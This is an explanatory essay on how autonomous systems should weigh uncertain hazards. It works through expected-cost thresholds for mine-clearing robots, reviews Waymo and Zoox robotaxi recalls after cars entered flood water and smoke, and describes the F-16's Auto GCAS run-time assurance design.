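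FindMine, a drone-mounted radar, did better in June 2025, when it found every target at a training site in Ukraine. Its makers specify it for metal mines in dry, uniform soil, so the result does not necessarily conflict with the poor figure for plastic in Oklahoma. Wet soil increased its false alarms, and false navigation signals made the drone crash. Laboratory work on automatic recognition is also at an early stage. *HoloMine* (2025) tested models on images from another kind of radar. The best reached 69% on F1, a score that falls with both misses and false alarms, and the paper called this unsatisfactory for mines.

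Sound may provide a separate clue, because a buried mine vibrates at a frequency that depends on its size and construction. Bakhtiari Rad and colleagues, also writing in FastTIMES, tested a dummy anti-tank mine that resonated at 101 Hz in the laboratory. Under a limestone road the frequency rose to about 121 Hz at a depth of 5 cm and 160 Hz at 15 cm, while under grass it stayed below 110 Hz. A robot would have to allow for soil and depth to recognise the mine by its frequency.

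A few new sensors detect the explosive itself. GICHD's *5th Meeting of the Mine Action Innovation Technical Group (ITG)* (2026) records a presentation by Andy Haefner of Gamma Reality, whose ground robot fires neutrons into the soil and measures the returning gamma rays. These show the proportions of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. The system can also map the explosive in three dimensions, which is the closest any of these methods comes to measuring the charge. The robot can detect an anti-personnel mine 15 cm down within 15 seconds. It produced no false alarms in about 30 samples, but a true rate of nearly 10% could give the same result, and the first trials used a substitute for TNT.

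### When the robot should continue

Let A be the cost of striking a small mine, T the cost of striking a large one and S the cost of stopping for help. All three must be in the same unit, such as hours of lost work. If the chance that the mine is large is p, the average cost of continuing is p × T + (1 − p) × A. The robot should continue when this is less than S, which means when

p < (S − A) / (T − A).

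The formula assumes that striking a large mine loses more hours of work than stopping, and that stopping loses more than striking a small mine. It also assumes that nobody is close enough for the blast to hurt them. A team that cannot guarantee that people will be out of range should not use hours of work as its measure.

Suppose, as an invented example, that continuing takes 1 hour if the mine is small and 200 hours if it is large, while stopping takes 6 hours either way. The robot should then stop if the chance that the mine is large is above 5/199, or about 2.5%. If 5% of the mines in the area are large, continuing takes about 11 hours on average, so the robot should stop at every mine.

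Suppose the robot now has a sensor that flags 90% of large mines and mistakenly flags 10% of small ones. Out of 1,000 mines, 50 are large and 950 are small. The sensor flags 45 of the large mines and 95 of the small ones, so 32% of the mines it flags are large. Of the 860 mines it doesn't flag, only 5 are large.

| Sensor reading | Chance of a large mine | Average cost of continuing | Better choice |
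|---|---|---|---|
| None taken | 5% | 11 hours | Stop, for 6 hours |
| Silence | 0.6% | 2.2 hours | Continue |
| Flag | 32% | 65 hours | Stop, for 6 hours |

Stopping at the 140 flagged mines loses 840 hours. Continuing over the rest loses 855 hours to the small mines and 1,000 to the 5 large ones. The average loss is about 2.7 hours per mine, less than half of the 6 hours lost by stopping every time.

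After a flag, the robot should stop, even though the mine is still about twice as likely to be small as large. A robot that acted only on the most probable type would treat the mine as small and continue. *An Evidence Hierarchy for Bayesian Object Classification via OSINT-Aided Heterogeneous Sensor Fusion* (Nausner and Hubner, 2026) describes a program that combines data from several sensors with knowledge of the terrain and outputs the most probable type of threat. It was right in up to 95% of simulated cases. The program also calculates a probability for every type, and a robot would need those probabilities more than the label.

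The limit is sensitive to the time lost to a large mine, which is also the hardest loss to estimate. If that loss is 1,000 hours instead of 200, perhaps because the team has no spare machine, the limit drops to 0.5%, and the robot should stop even when the sensor is silent.

### What another reading is worth

In the example, the sensor reduces the average time lost from 6 hours to 2.7, so a reading is worth taking if it takes less than about 3.3 hours. A 30-second radar scan would be well worth it. A perfect sensor would reduce the average to 1.25 hours.

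A sensor reading is useful only if it could change what the robot does. With this sensor, it can do so only when between about 0.3% and 19% of the mines in the area are large. If the share is lower, the robot should proceed even when the sensor flags a mine as large, and if it is higher, the robot should stop even when the sensor does not.

Sensor quality matters in the same way. Suppose the sensor flagged only 56% of large mines, about the rate at which cart radar detected plastic objects in Oklahoma, and still flagged 10% of small ones. When it flagged nothing, there would still be a 2.5% chance that the mine was large, right at the limit. Using the sensor would then be almost no better than stopping every time.

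After a flag, a single extra reading is useless because even if it is silent, the two readings cancel out, the chance returns to 5%, and the robot should still stop. However, two silent readings after the flag would bring the chance down to 0.6%. Planning for both saves about 2 hours on average, before subtracting the time they take, but a robot that looks only one reading ahead would miss this saving.

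*Adaptive Multi-Modality Sensing of Landmines*, by He, Ji and colleagues, presents a method that does look further ahead. A simulated robot carries a metal detector and a radar. At each step it can move and take a reading with either sensor, or declare what is in the ground. After every reading it updates the probability of each kind of object, then chooses the action with the best expected long-run result. The robot loses 1 point for each reading, 100 for calling a mine harmless and 50 for calling a harmless object a mine. It gains 10 for a correct answer.

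With these values, a robot choosing between "metal mine" and "clean" would choose "clean" unless the chance of a mine was above about 35%, a surprisingly high threshold. He and colleagues say that the units are arbitrary and that different values would produce different behaviour. Their robot also earns 5 points when it mistakes one type of mine for another. That makes sense if a person will dig up the mine either way, but for a robot about to strike it, mistaking a large mine for a small one is the worst error.

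The calculation for repeated readings also assumes that their errors are independent. A second pass over the same plastic mine in the same wet soil may repeat the first error. Switching from the metal detector to radar, or approaching from another side, gives better evidence than taking the same reading again.

### Treating every unknown as the largest threat

A simpler rule is to treat every mine as the largest plausible one until something rules that out. This requires no estimate of how common large mines are, so a wrong estimate cannot make the rule fail. An operator can also easily check whether the robot followed it.

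This rule gives the right answer in the example with 5% large mines and no sensor. If only 1% are large, continuing would lose about 3 hours on average, and stopping every time would lose about 3 hours more than that. With the sensor and 5% large mines, stopping every time loses more than twice as much time as following the readings.

Human deminers already follow a similar rule, since they have to investigate every false alarm as though it were a mine. According to Physics World, they waste about 50 hours on false alarms for each mine they excavate. Simone Santoro, a researcher at the Italian agency ENEA, told the GICHD meeting that deminers may spend up to 90% of their time on harmless signals.

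A flail has an advantage over a person here because it can hit scrap metal without much harm. Haefner estimated at the same meeting that only one in 30 signals from metal detectors and radar is a mine. If 5% of those mines are large, a signal has less than a 0.2% chance of being a large mine, so the robot should drive on. Stopping becomes worthwhile once the robot has good evidence that the object is a mine.

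Deciding what is "plausible" also requires a judgement about probability. Ćosić and Ćatović describe how former war zones can contain unexploded aircraft bombs of 500 kg or more, which people usually find by chance while digging foundations or laying pipes. No mine-clearing robot could survive one. If such a bomb counts as plausible everywhere, the robot can never work, so somebody has to decide where the chance is small enough to ignore. The rule is most useful where that decision has a clear basis, such as records showing which mines an army laid.

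### Making the robot stop less often

A robot that keeps stopping may be too slow to be worth using, and operators might start to override it. Even with the sensor in the example, it would stop at one mine in seven, and about two-thirds of those stops would be for small mines. This objection is serious, but a designer can change each of the numbers behind it.

Better sensing reduces unnecessary stops. If the sensor wrongly flagged 2% of small mines instead of 10%, the robot would stop at about 6% of mines, and most of those stops would be for large mines.

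The team can also shorten each stop by dealing with the mine from a distance. For example, the robot could place a small explosive charge beside it and back away, without waiting for a person to clear a path. If this cut the time lost to a stop from 6 hours to 2, the limit would fall to 0.5%. The robot should then stop every time, even after a silent reading, and the average time lost would still be lower than before.

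A robot that stops for help also needs a working communications link. *Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Lessons Learned* (Blackburn, Laird and Everett, 2001) drew on more than 50 experts and concluded that communications are undependable, partly because of jamming. If the link fails, a 6-hour stop may last much longer. *Lessons from risk assessment of countermine robotic systems* (Chappell, Moses and Aeillo, 2011) adds that developers tend to focus more on neutralising the threat than on getting the robot there and investigating. A good charge-placing arm is of little use if the robot cannot position its sensor over the mine.

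A sacrificial tool reduces the time lost when a robot strikes a large mine. In the Swedish tests, the strengthened tiller needed only 4 hours of repair after an 8 kg blast, less than the 6 hours lost by stopping in the example. A robot should therefore not stop for such a mine if the tool is sure to catch it. Suppose instead that 2% of large mines get past the tool and explode under the tracks, and that the robot loses 200 hours each time. The average time lost to a large mine is then about 8 hours, and the robot should continue unless the chance that the mine is large is above roughly 70%. This reasoning applies only to charges that the tool can withstand, since a stacked pair of mines could destroy both the tool and the machine behind it.

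Another option is to make the whole robot expendable. Blackburn and colleagues argue that many simple robots are better than one complex one, although they warn that a large group is harder to control. A cheap robot could go first and set off the mine, and the expensive machine could follow.

The mines a team has already found are evidence of how large the next one is likely to be. Suppose that 90% of fields are almost entirely anti-personnel, with 1% large mines, and the other 10% are mixed, with 41% large mines. Across all fields, the chance that the first mine is large is 5%. If it is large, the field is probably mixed, and the chance that the next mine is large rises to 34%. The robot should then stop at every mine, because even if its sensor did not indicate a large mine, the chance of one would still be about 5%. If the first three mines are all small, the chance that the fourth is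 large falls to 1.9%, and the robot can continue without a sensor. This calculation is consistent with Smith's rule that work must stop after an unexpectedly large hazard.

### Wrong estimates and missing threats

The 5% in the example is a *prior*, the estimated chance that a mine is large before the sensor takes a reading. If the true figure is 20%, there is still a 2.7% chance that the mine is large when the sensor stays silent, and the robot should stop. A robot programmed with 5% will keep going and lose an average of 6.3 hours per mine, slightly more than if it had no sensor and always stopped.

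Priors can differ over short distances. Nausner and Hubner take roads, junctions, bends and grassland from an online map and use expert knowledge to give each its own probabilities for four types of threat. In a simpler simulation, they tested the effect of random errors in the priors. They report that the method works well with mismatched priors, but they measure success by whether it names the right type. A robot with a 2.5% limit could still make a serious mistake because of an error in the priors too small to change the most probable type.

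Their map also shows how the program can rule out a threat entirely. On grassland, two of the four types have a prior of exactly zero. Because the program multiplies the prior by the evidence, no sensor reading, however strong, can raise the probability of either type above zero. The program also can't identify a type that is missing from its list. In both cases, the probabilities must still add up to 100%, so the program divides them among the wrong types and may give one of them a high probability.

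A sensor's error rates can be wrong too. Suppose half of the large mines in the example are low-metal models that the sensor never flags. A mine that the sensor does not flag then has a 3.1% chance of being large. A robot that still uses the 90% detection rate continues and loses an average of 7.1 hours. The TM-62P3 could cause this error with a detector like APEX, because a 90% rate measured only on metal mines would not show how often the detector flags it.

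Different soil can also make a detector less reliable. *Unsupervised Detection of Underground Tunnels in Ground-Penetrating Radar Using Depth-Restricted Reconstruction Scoring* (2026) reports a radar system for finding tunnels that gave false alarms on 1.6% of readings at its original site and 9.3% on irrigated soil. Recalibrating the system with a short survey reduced the rate on irrigated soil to 4.2%. The researchers could not measure how many tunnels the system would miss there, and for a mine-clearing robot, misses matter more than false alarms.

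One partial remedy is to reserve some probability for "none of the above" and assign it the same loss as a large mine. The robot of He and colleagues asks a person to dig when it gets a reading unlike any it has seen, or when it has measured an area extensively and still cannot decide. If the object is new, the robot adds it to its list. This helps only if the new threat produces an unusual reading. A low-metal anti-tank mine with a nail in the soil above it might produce a metal-detector reading like that of ordinary scrap.

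## Robotaxis that drove into flood water and smoke

Most water on roads is shallow enough to drive through, but some is deep enough to float a car, and the two can look alike from a distance. A robotaxi may therefore be unable to judge the danger of a flooded road, much like a robot that finds a mine of unknown size. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi fleet in the United States, had trouble with flooded roads in three cities in 2026.

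On 20 April an empty Waymo car drove into flood water in San Antonio, Texas, and the current swept it into Salado Creek, as AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reported. It was the second recent case of a Waymo having trouble with flooding in the city, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes*.

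In its recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Waymo said the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed" on a road with a 40 mph speed limit (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Waymo defined the defect more generally, saying that on higher-speed roads its cars may slow down but not stop when they detect a lane that may be too flooded to cross.

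The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, nearly the whole fleet, and Waymo owned all of them. On the day of the accident, Waymo applied an interim remedy that narrowed the cars' operational design domain. Weather-related controls and map changes kept cars off higher-speed roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding.

Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. Five days later, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing the remedy. The two documents establish where and when the cars may drive, but not what a car will do differently the next time it reaches deep water.

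### Noticing water and judging its depth

The car in San Antonio detected the water and recognized that it might be impassable, but slowed down as though the water were shallow. Slowing down suits a large puddle, where the main danger is a skid, but it does little for a car in water deep enough to lift it.

Slowing can still help if it gives the car a better view and the car can stop before reaching the water. The car should then usually stop even if the water is probably shallow, as with a mine that may be large.

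Waymo (2026) says its newest system combines cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing pulses of laser light. Calm water causes problems for all three sensors because it acts like a mirror at low viewing angles.

| Sensor | What it receives from standing water | What that reveals about depth |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Reflections of the sky and buildings, plus ripples and mud | Little, unless the water is clear and close, or a kerb or post sticks out of it |
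| Lidar | Few returns, because most pulses bounce away; sometimes false points below the road, from reflected objects | The position of the water's edge, but rarely the bottom |
| Radar | A weak return from a smooth surface and a stronger one from waves | Almost nothing, because waves at car-radar frequencies travel less than a millimetre into water |

A faster car has to judge the water from farther away, where the surface reflects more light. For a sensor 2 metres above the water, the surface reflects about 11% of the light from 5 metres away, 54% from 20 metres and 73% from 40 metres. A car travelling at 40 mph needs about 40 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, a reasonable rate on a wet road. It must therefore decide whether to stop while the surface still hides most of what lies beneath. This may partly explain why Waymo's defect concerned higher-speed roads,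 though the filing leaves the cause field blank.

A thin film of rain can produce the same reflections as half a metre of water. Waymo (2022) listed reflections from wet roads, and droplets and dirt on the sensors, among the ways weather can affect its system. Flood water is also often muddy, which hides the road even from directly above.

A detailed map can supply the missing depth. If the map records the height of a road that dips under a bridge, and the car finds the water's edge 60 cm higher than the bottom of the dip, the water at the bottom is about 60 cm deep. The calculation assumes that the water is level and that the road is still there. It is also sensitive to small errors, since misplacing the edge by 5 metres on a road with a 2% slope changes the estimated depth by 10 cm.

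Even an accurate depth estimate may not show whether a car can cross flood water safely. AccuWeather warns that shallow-looking water can hide stalled vehicles, washed-out pavement or a fast current. A current can push a car sideways at a depth the car could cross in still water.

Other vehicles provide more direct evidence, since the height of the water against a passing car's wheels shows how deep it is. Waymo (2025) described a system for winter driving that draws on the behaviour of other road users and uses each car as a mobile weather station. The same approach could help with floods, but a lorry can cross water that would stop a taxi, and human drivers misjudge floods too. Once a car gets stuck, it can also warn the rest of the fleet to avoid the street.

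### The storm that came before the warning

The interim remedy failed a month later, on 20 May, when a storm flooded Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. A weather station in the city measured 4.27 inches of rain (about 108 mm) in two hours, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). Videos showed a Waymo stalled with water up to its headlights.

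According to Waymo's explanation in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, an empty car became stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's other internal triggers took effect. Debris had clogged the storm drains, so rainfall alone would not have shown which streets were about to flood.

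The interim remedy depended on predicting where floods were likely and keeping cars away. When the prediction came too late, a car still had to assess the water by itself, and the remedy had not improved its ability to do so. Waymo's weather monitoring had in effect missed the flood, and the cars had no dependable backup.

The best account of what the cars did comes from a passenger, Rachael Knudsen, who is a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). Her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours because her taxi got stuck three times.

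The first time, the car was trying to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park, where a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it entered a flooded road at normal speed, jerked to a stop and got out by itself after 5 to 10 minutes. Finally, at a flooded stretch under a bridge, it chose the right lane, where the water was deeper, although cars in the left lane were getting through more easily. An agent had to reverse it again.

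Pulling over is normally a good fallback, but in the car park it took the taxi into the hazard it was meant to escape. A restriction on higher-speed roads would not have prevented this. On the second occasion, the car may have failed to detect the water or classified it as shallow, and a passenger cannot tell which. Under the bridge, the car apparently made poor use of the evidence about depth from traffic in the next lane.

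The car also kept driving after the first two incidents. A human driver who had been stuck twice would probably have expected more flooding ahead and might have waited on high ground. Waymo told the newspaper that only one vehicle in Atlanta needed recovery that day and that "a handful" of others were temporarily delayed.

The problem in San Francisco on 18 November was instead that Waymo cars stopped in the road. Barmann reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026) that one stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the street's few passable lanes. Another car, carrying a passenger, stopped in a flooded junction, and staff took half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane by remote control, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026).

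Stopping short of the water protected the car on Oak Street better than driving in. But the mine-clearing calculation included only the hours the robot's own team would lose by stopping. In a city, much of the delay falls on other people, possibly including an ambulance crew in the queue behind. A car that detects water early enough to turn into a side street can avoid the flood without blocking the road.

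### A fire scene hidden by smoke

Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox had a comparable failure on 20 June 2026. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places it in Las Vegas. Emergency crews were responding to a fire obscured by heavy smoke and had not yet put out traffic cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty Zoox entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. Nobody was injured.

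Zoox described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations, particularly at emergency scenes. The failure was at least partly one of detection, whereas the Waymo in San Antonio detected the water but misjudged it. The Zoox braked, so it must have detected something, but by then it was already inside the scene. Like Waymo, Zoox left the space for the cause blank.

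Unlike flood water, smoke usually doesn't damage a car that drives through it, but it can hide hazards such as a firefighter or a hose. Dense smoke blocks a camera's view and scatters lidar's laser pulses. Radar passes through it much better but gives a coarser picture. A car that detects smoke should therefore treat the space behind the smoke as unknown, even if its sensors report no obstacle there.

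The recall covered all 105 affected Zoox vehicles. After deciding on the recall on 7 July, the company first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires. On 15 July it released software that detects and responds to heavy smoke better. Zoox thus changed the car's own behaviour within 25 days of the event, which Waymo had not done when it filed its flood recall.

Zoox told NHTSA that it had found no other event of this kind. This is weak evidence that the problem was rare, because the software had been in use for less than three months and on only 105 cars. The filing also contains no test results for the new software.

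The week before the recall became public, the top US road safety official told self-driving companies to address a "clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). A car that stops at such a scene may still endanger others, because it can block a fire engine. In Las Vegas, the crews placed cones across two of the three lanes only after the Zoox had backed away.

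### Grading the risk of roadworks by camera

Traffic cones are easier for a car to recognise than flood water or smoke, because people place them to be seen. *Operational Design Domain Exit Detection and Risk Assessment for Roadworks Scenarios* (Subramanian, Sajikumar and Büker, 2026) describes a monitor that uses such objects to detect a hazard and grade it. The paper assumes a car whose operational design domain excludes roadworks, so the car needs a fallback when it reaches a work zone.

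They trained an image-recognition program on a collection of roadworks images. For each camera frame, it calculates three quantities:

- the distance to the nearest roadworks object;
- the probability that roadworks are present, giving more weight to objects that fill more of the image;
- a risk score that combines distance and probability, and also takes account of workers and work vehicles.

The risk score is meant to help the car choose a minimal risk manoeuvre. If a zone is distant and has a low score, the car might have time to change lanes or take another road, but if a zone is close and has a high score, it might need to brake immediately. Subramanian and colleagues leave the logic for making this choice to later integration.

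Because a single frame can be wrong, the program smooths each quantity with an *exponential moving average*, which blends every new reading with the previous average. This reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Suppose each new frame counts for 20% of the average and the camera takes 10 frames a second. If the probability of roadworks jumps from 0 to 1, the smoothed value takes 11 frames to pass 0.9. At 40 mph the car travels about 20 metres in that time.

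Such a delay matters little on a long straight approach, one of the study's two test scenarios, but much more in the other, where the car comes upon the work zone suddenly after a turn. The researchers report that the system detected exits from the operational design domain in advance, but they judged the results qualitatively. Two scenarios are too few to show how often the monitor would miss a work zone or raise a false alarm.

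A similar monitor would be harder to build for floods, because the water hides the most important fact about them, whereas workers and vehicles are visible signs of how dangerous a work zone is. The program might also have worked poorly at the Las Vegas fire, where there were no cones and smoke covered the scene.

Recognition alone would not solve the roadworks problem either. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones, possibly because they failed to recognise the zone or because they were "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards. In the second case, a car could recognise roadworks and still enter them to avoid something it wrongly ranked as worse.

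### Suspending service on a forecast

An operator can keep the fleet off the road, a fallback that no single car has. It may exclude certain streets during heavy rain, reduce the number of cars, or suspend service in a whole city. Each of these measures shrinks the operational design domain before a car reaches its limit.

In May, Waymo suspended service in four Texas cities (Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio), in Nashville, and in Atlanta, which had flooded. The Texas pause was a precaution against forecast storms, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026).

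Suspending service works even if the cars are poor at judging the depth of water. It also prevents cars from stopping in lanes that other people need. Its main weakness is that the operator has to act before the water rises, while the cars already on the road still have time and a dry route to get back.

Waymo had monitored the November storm in San Francisco for hours and reduced its fleet beforehand, but it did not suspend service until after 11 a.m., Infobae reported. The mayor said at least five cars got stuck in flooded streets. Reducing the fleet puts fewer cars in danger but does not make each remaining car less likely to get stuck.

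Five days later, Waymo acted sooner, suspending service across the Bay Area before the storms arrived. The suspension began at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, and the company cited forecasts of an atmospheric river (a long band of moist air that brings heavy rain), exceptionally high tides and official safety advice, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that the company wanted to help keep roads clear for emergency crews and had set no date for resuming.

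World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務* reported that newer forecasts then predicted less rain and wind than the mayor had first warned of. The milder forecasts did not make the suspension a mistake, because the tides could flood low-lying roads with little or no rain, and an operator that waits until a flood is certain will often suspend service too late. But every such suspension leaves riders without the service, and this one did so in the week of Thanksgiving.

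Suspending service can cause considerable disruption. Atlanta's service stayed closed for a week after a storm that lasted a few hours, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). San Antonio had the longest shutdown in Waymo's history. In May, Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week in ten major cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). That averages about 50,000 weekly trips per city, although the cities differ in size.

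Some of those passengers will travel with a human driver instead. According to Waymo's own data from 170 million miles, its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. If that advantage also held in heavy rain, a long suspension could cause more harm on ordinary wet streets than it prevented on flooded ones. But the figure is an average, and the cars are presumably no safer than human drivers when they drive into deep water.

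If its cars could judge water better, Waymo could suspend service less often and for shorter periods. This would also help with floods that weather forecasts don't cover, such as one from a burst water main. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how a car would respond to a road flooded that way, and Waymo did not answer.

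## A fighter jet that takes over from its pilot to avoid the ground

A robotaxi that reaches flood water can usually stop, even if it blocks the road, but a fighter jet diving towards the ground cannot. The jet's pilot may also be unconscious, because a hard turn can drain blood from the brain. Many F-16s therefore carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over the controls for a few seconds to prevent a crash.

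In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). The student did not respond to spoken warnings in the cockpit or to radio calls from the instructor, who was watching from another jet. Auto GCAS, the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system, then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student woke during the manoeuvre and pulled harder, according to *Auto GCAS* by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA.

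### From prediction to recovery

The system repeats the same steps throughout the flight:

1. It reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude from the navigation equipment.
2. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. On the F-16 the recovery is always the same: roll until the wings are level, then pull up at 5g.
3. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
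4. If the path clears the terrain, the pilot keeps control. If not, the system carries out the recovery.
5. As soon as the aircraft is on course to clear the ground, the system gives control back.

The system predicts the path the jet would take if it began a pull-up now. Even if the jet is heading straight for a mountain, the system stays inactive as long as that path clears the mountain.

The height needed for the recovery grows with the square of the speed. In a 60-degree dive at a steady 400 knots, a 5g pull uses about 510 metres before the aircraft is level, and at 500 knots it uses about 790 metres. Rolling upright first adds to the height needed, because at 400 knots the aircraft loses nearly 180 metres every second until the pull begins.

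The system gives control back whether or not the pilot is awake. If the pilot is still unconscious and the jet starts to descend again, the system has to repeat the rescue.

### Why the system acts so late

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". "Do no harm" means that the system must not activate during mid-air refuelling and that the pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery. "Do not interfere" means that the system must not activate during a landing and that the pilot must be able to switch it off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

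Fighter pilots have to fly low and dive at targets, so an automatic recovery that comes too early could ruin an attack. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single false "fly-up".

In 1995, researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out how late the system should act. The pilots then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the moment when a recovery would barely scrape the ground. An activation within that window counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

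*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) also requires the recovery to push at least one control to its maximum before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground. If a gentler manoeuvre would have been enough, the system acted too soon. However, a recovery that uses a control's full range leaves little room to correct an error. The F-16's 5g pull leaves a reserve, which the student in Arizona used after waking.

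A false alarm in a fighter may do more lasting harm than the six hours the robot lost in the mine-clearing example, because the pilot may switch the system off and lose its protection on every later flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system can prevent 98% of such fatal F-16 crashes. If acting earlier raised this to 100%, but the extra false alarms led more than 2% of pilots to switch the system off, the earlier-acting version would save fewer lives than the current one, assuming that those pilots faced the same risk as the others.

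Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where the more serious error is failing to detect a person in the doorway. A false alarm matters less because passengers can almost always take the stairs.

### Rescues and possible failures

*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. If the 98% estimate is right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

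Test flights began in 2009, and the Air Force started installing the system in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that within four months of that, the system had saved two pilots, one of them during a steep strafing attack.

Lockheed Martin now credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory gives lower figures of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, which are presumably older. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also counts 12 F-16s and adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. The F-22 has a single seat, so the combined total would be 15 aircraft and 16 pilots.

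To count a rescue, someone has to judge what would have happened without the system. In two incidents over Nevada, pilots passed out and the system activated at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. The Air Force Safety Center still credited the system with saving their lives, according to Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots' lives*.

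These totals cover only successes. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent, and the number of false fly-ups would show how often it interferes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that when the count was four pilots, the squadron that had tested the system was still testing fixes for "issues found in the field". The rescues do show that the system can work in the emergencies its makers designed it for.

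Taiwan's air force has had to wait for the system because its older F-16s have analogue flight controls. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reported that one of its pilots passed out on 8 December 2025, and the jet fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before a wingman's repeated calls woke the pilot. Another of its F-16s crashed into the sea on 6 January 2026. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned against blaming that crash on the lack of the system, which takes data from the mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed.

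Israel will soon fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy will begin installing it on two other types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### The general design and its rule

Auto GCAS is a form of run-time assurance. It follows a four-part pattern called the *Simplex architecture*, which computer scientists developed in the 1990s.

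| Part | Purpose | In the F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller | Carries out the mission; may be too complex to verify | The pilot |
| Backup controller | Keeps the machine safe | The roll and 5g pull |
| Monitor | Checks whether the backup would still work | The predicted path and the terrain map |
| Switch | Selects which controller's commands reach the machine | The logic that takes control and gives it back |

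The monitor has to look ahead, because a machine can be in serious trouble before it breaks any limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash.

Let x be the machine's present state, including its position and speed, and let u be the command that the main controller wants to give. F(x, u) is the state one step later. Let R be the set of *recoverable* states, meaning those from which the backup could keep the machine safe from then on. The recoverability rule is:

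**If F(x, u) is in R, apply u. Otherwise, apply the backup's command.**

If the machine starts in a recoverable state, this rule keeps it in one. When the monitor accepts a command, it has already checked that the next state is recoverable. When it rejects a command, the backup takes over in a state from which the backup can keep the machine safe, so the next state is recoverable too. The same argument applies at every later step. The argument holds only if F predicts the machine's motion correctly and the backup works as specified.

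Engineers can calculate R in advance, but for a complex machine this may be impractical, or the result may leave out many safe states. They can instead have the machine simulate the backup during operation. The simulated path must stay within the limits and end somewhere the machine can remain safely, such as at rest for a car or circling at a safe height for an aircraft. Auto GCAS also simulates its backup, but it requires only that the aircraft clear the terrain and then relies on the next check.

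### Why the backup is easier to verify

Commercial aviation rules treat a failure as "extremely improbable" if it happens less than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone can hardly show this, since a thousand aircraft flying continuously would need 114 years to complete a billion hours. Engineers need mathematical proof or detailed analysis, and a large neural network is often too complex for either.

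The backup has one aim and, in the F-16, one manoeuvre, so engineers can check it over the full range of speeds and dive angles without considering how to win a fight or choose a route. The proof of the recoverability rule also doesn't depend on how the main controller chooses its commands. A developer can therefore retrain or replace that controller without verifying the safety system again.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term, until engineers can prove enough about neural networks directly. The paper notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. Engineers can inspect its monitor, which supervises the pilot as the "black box."

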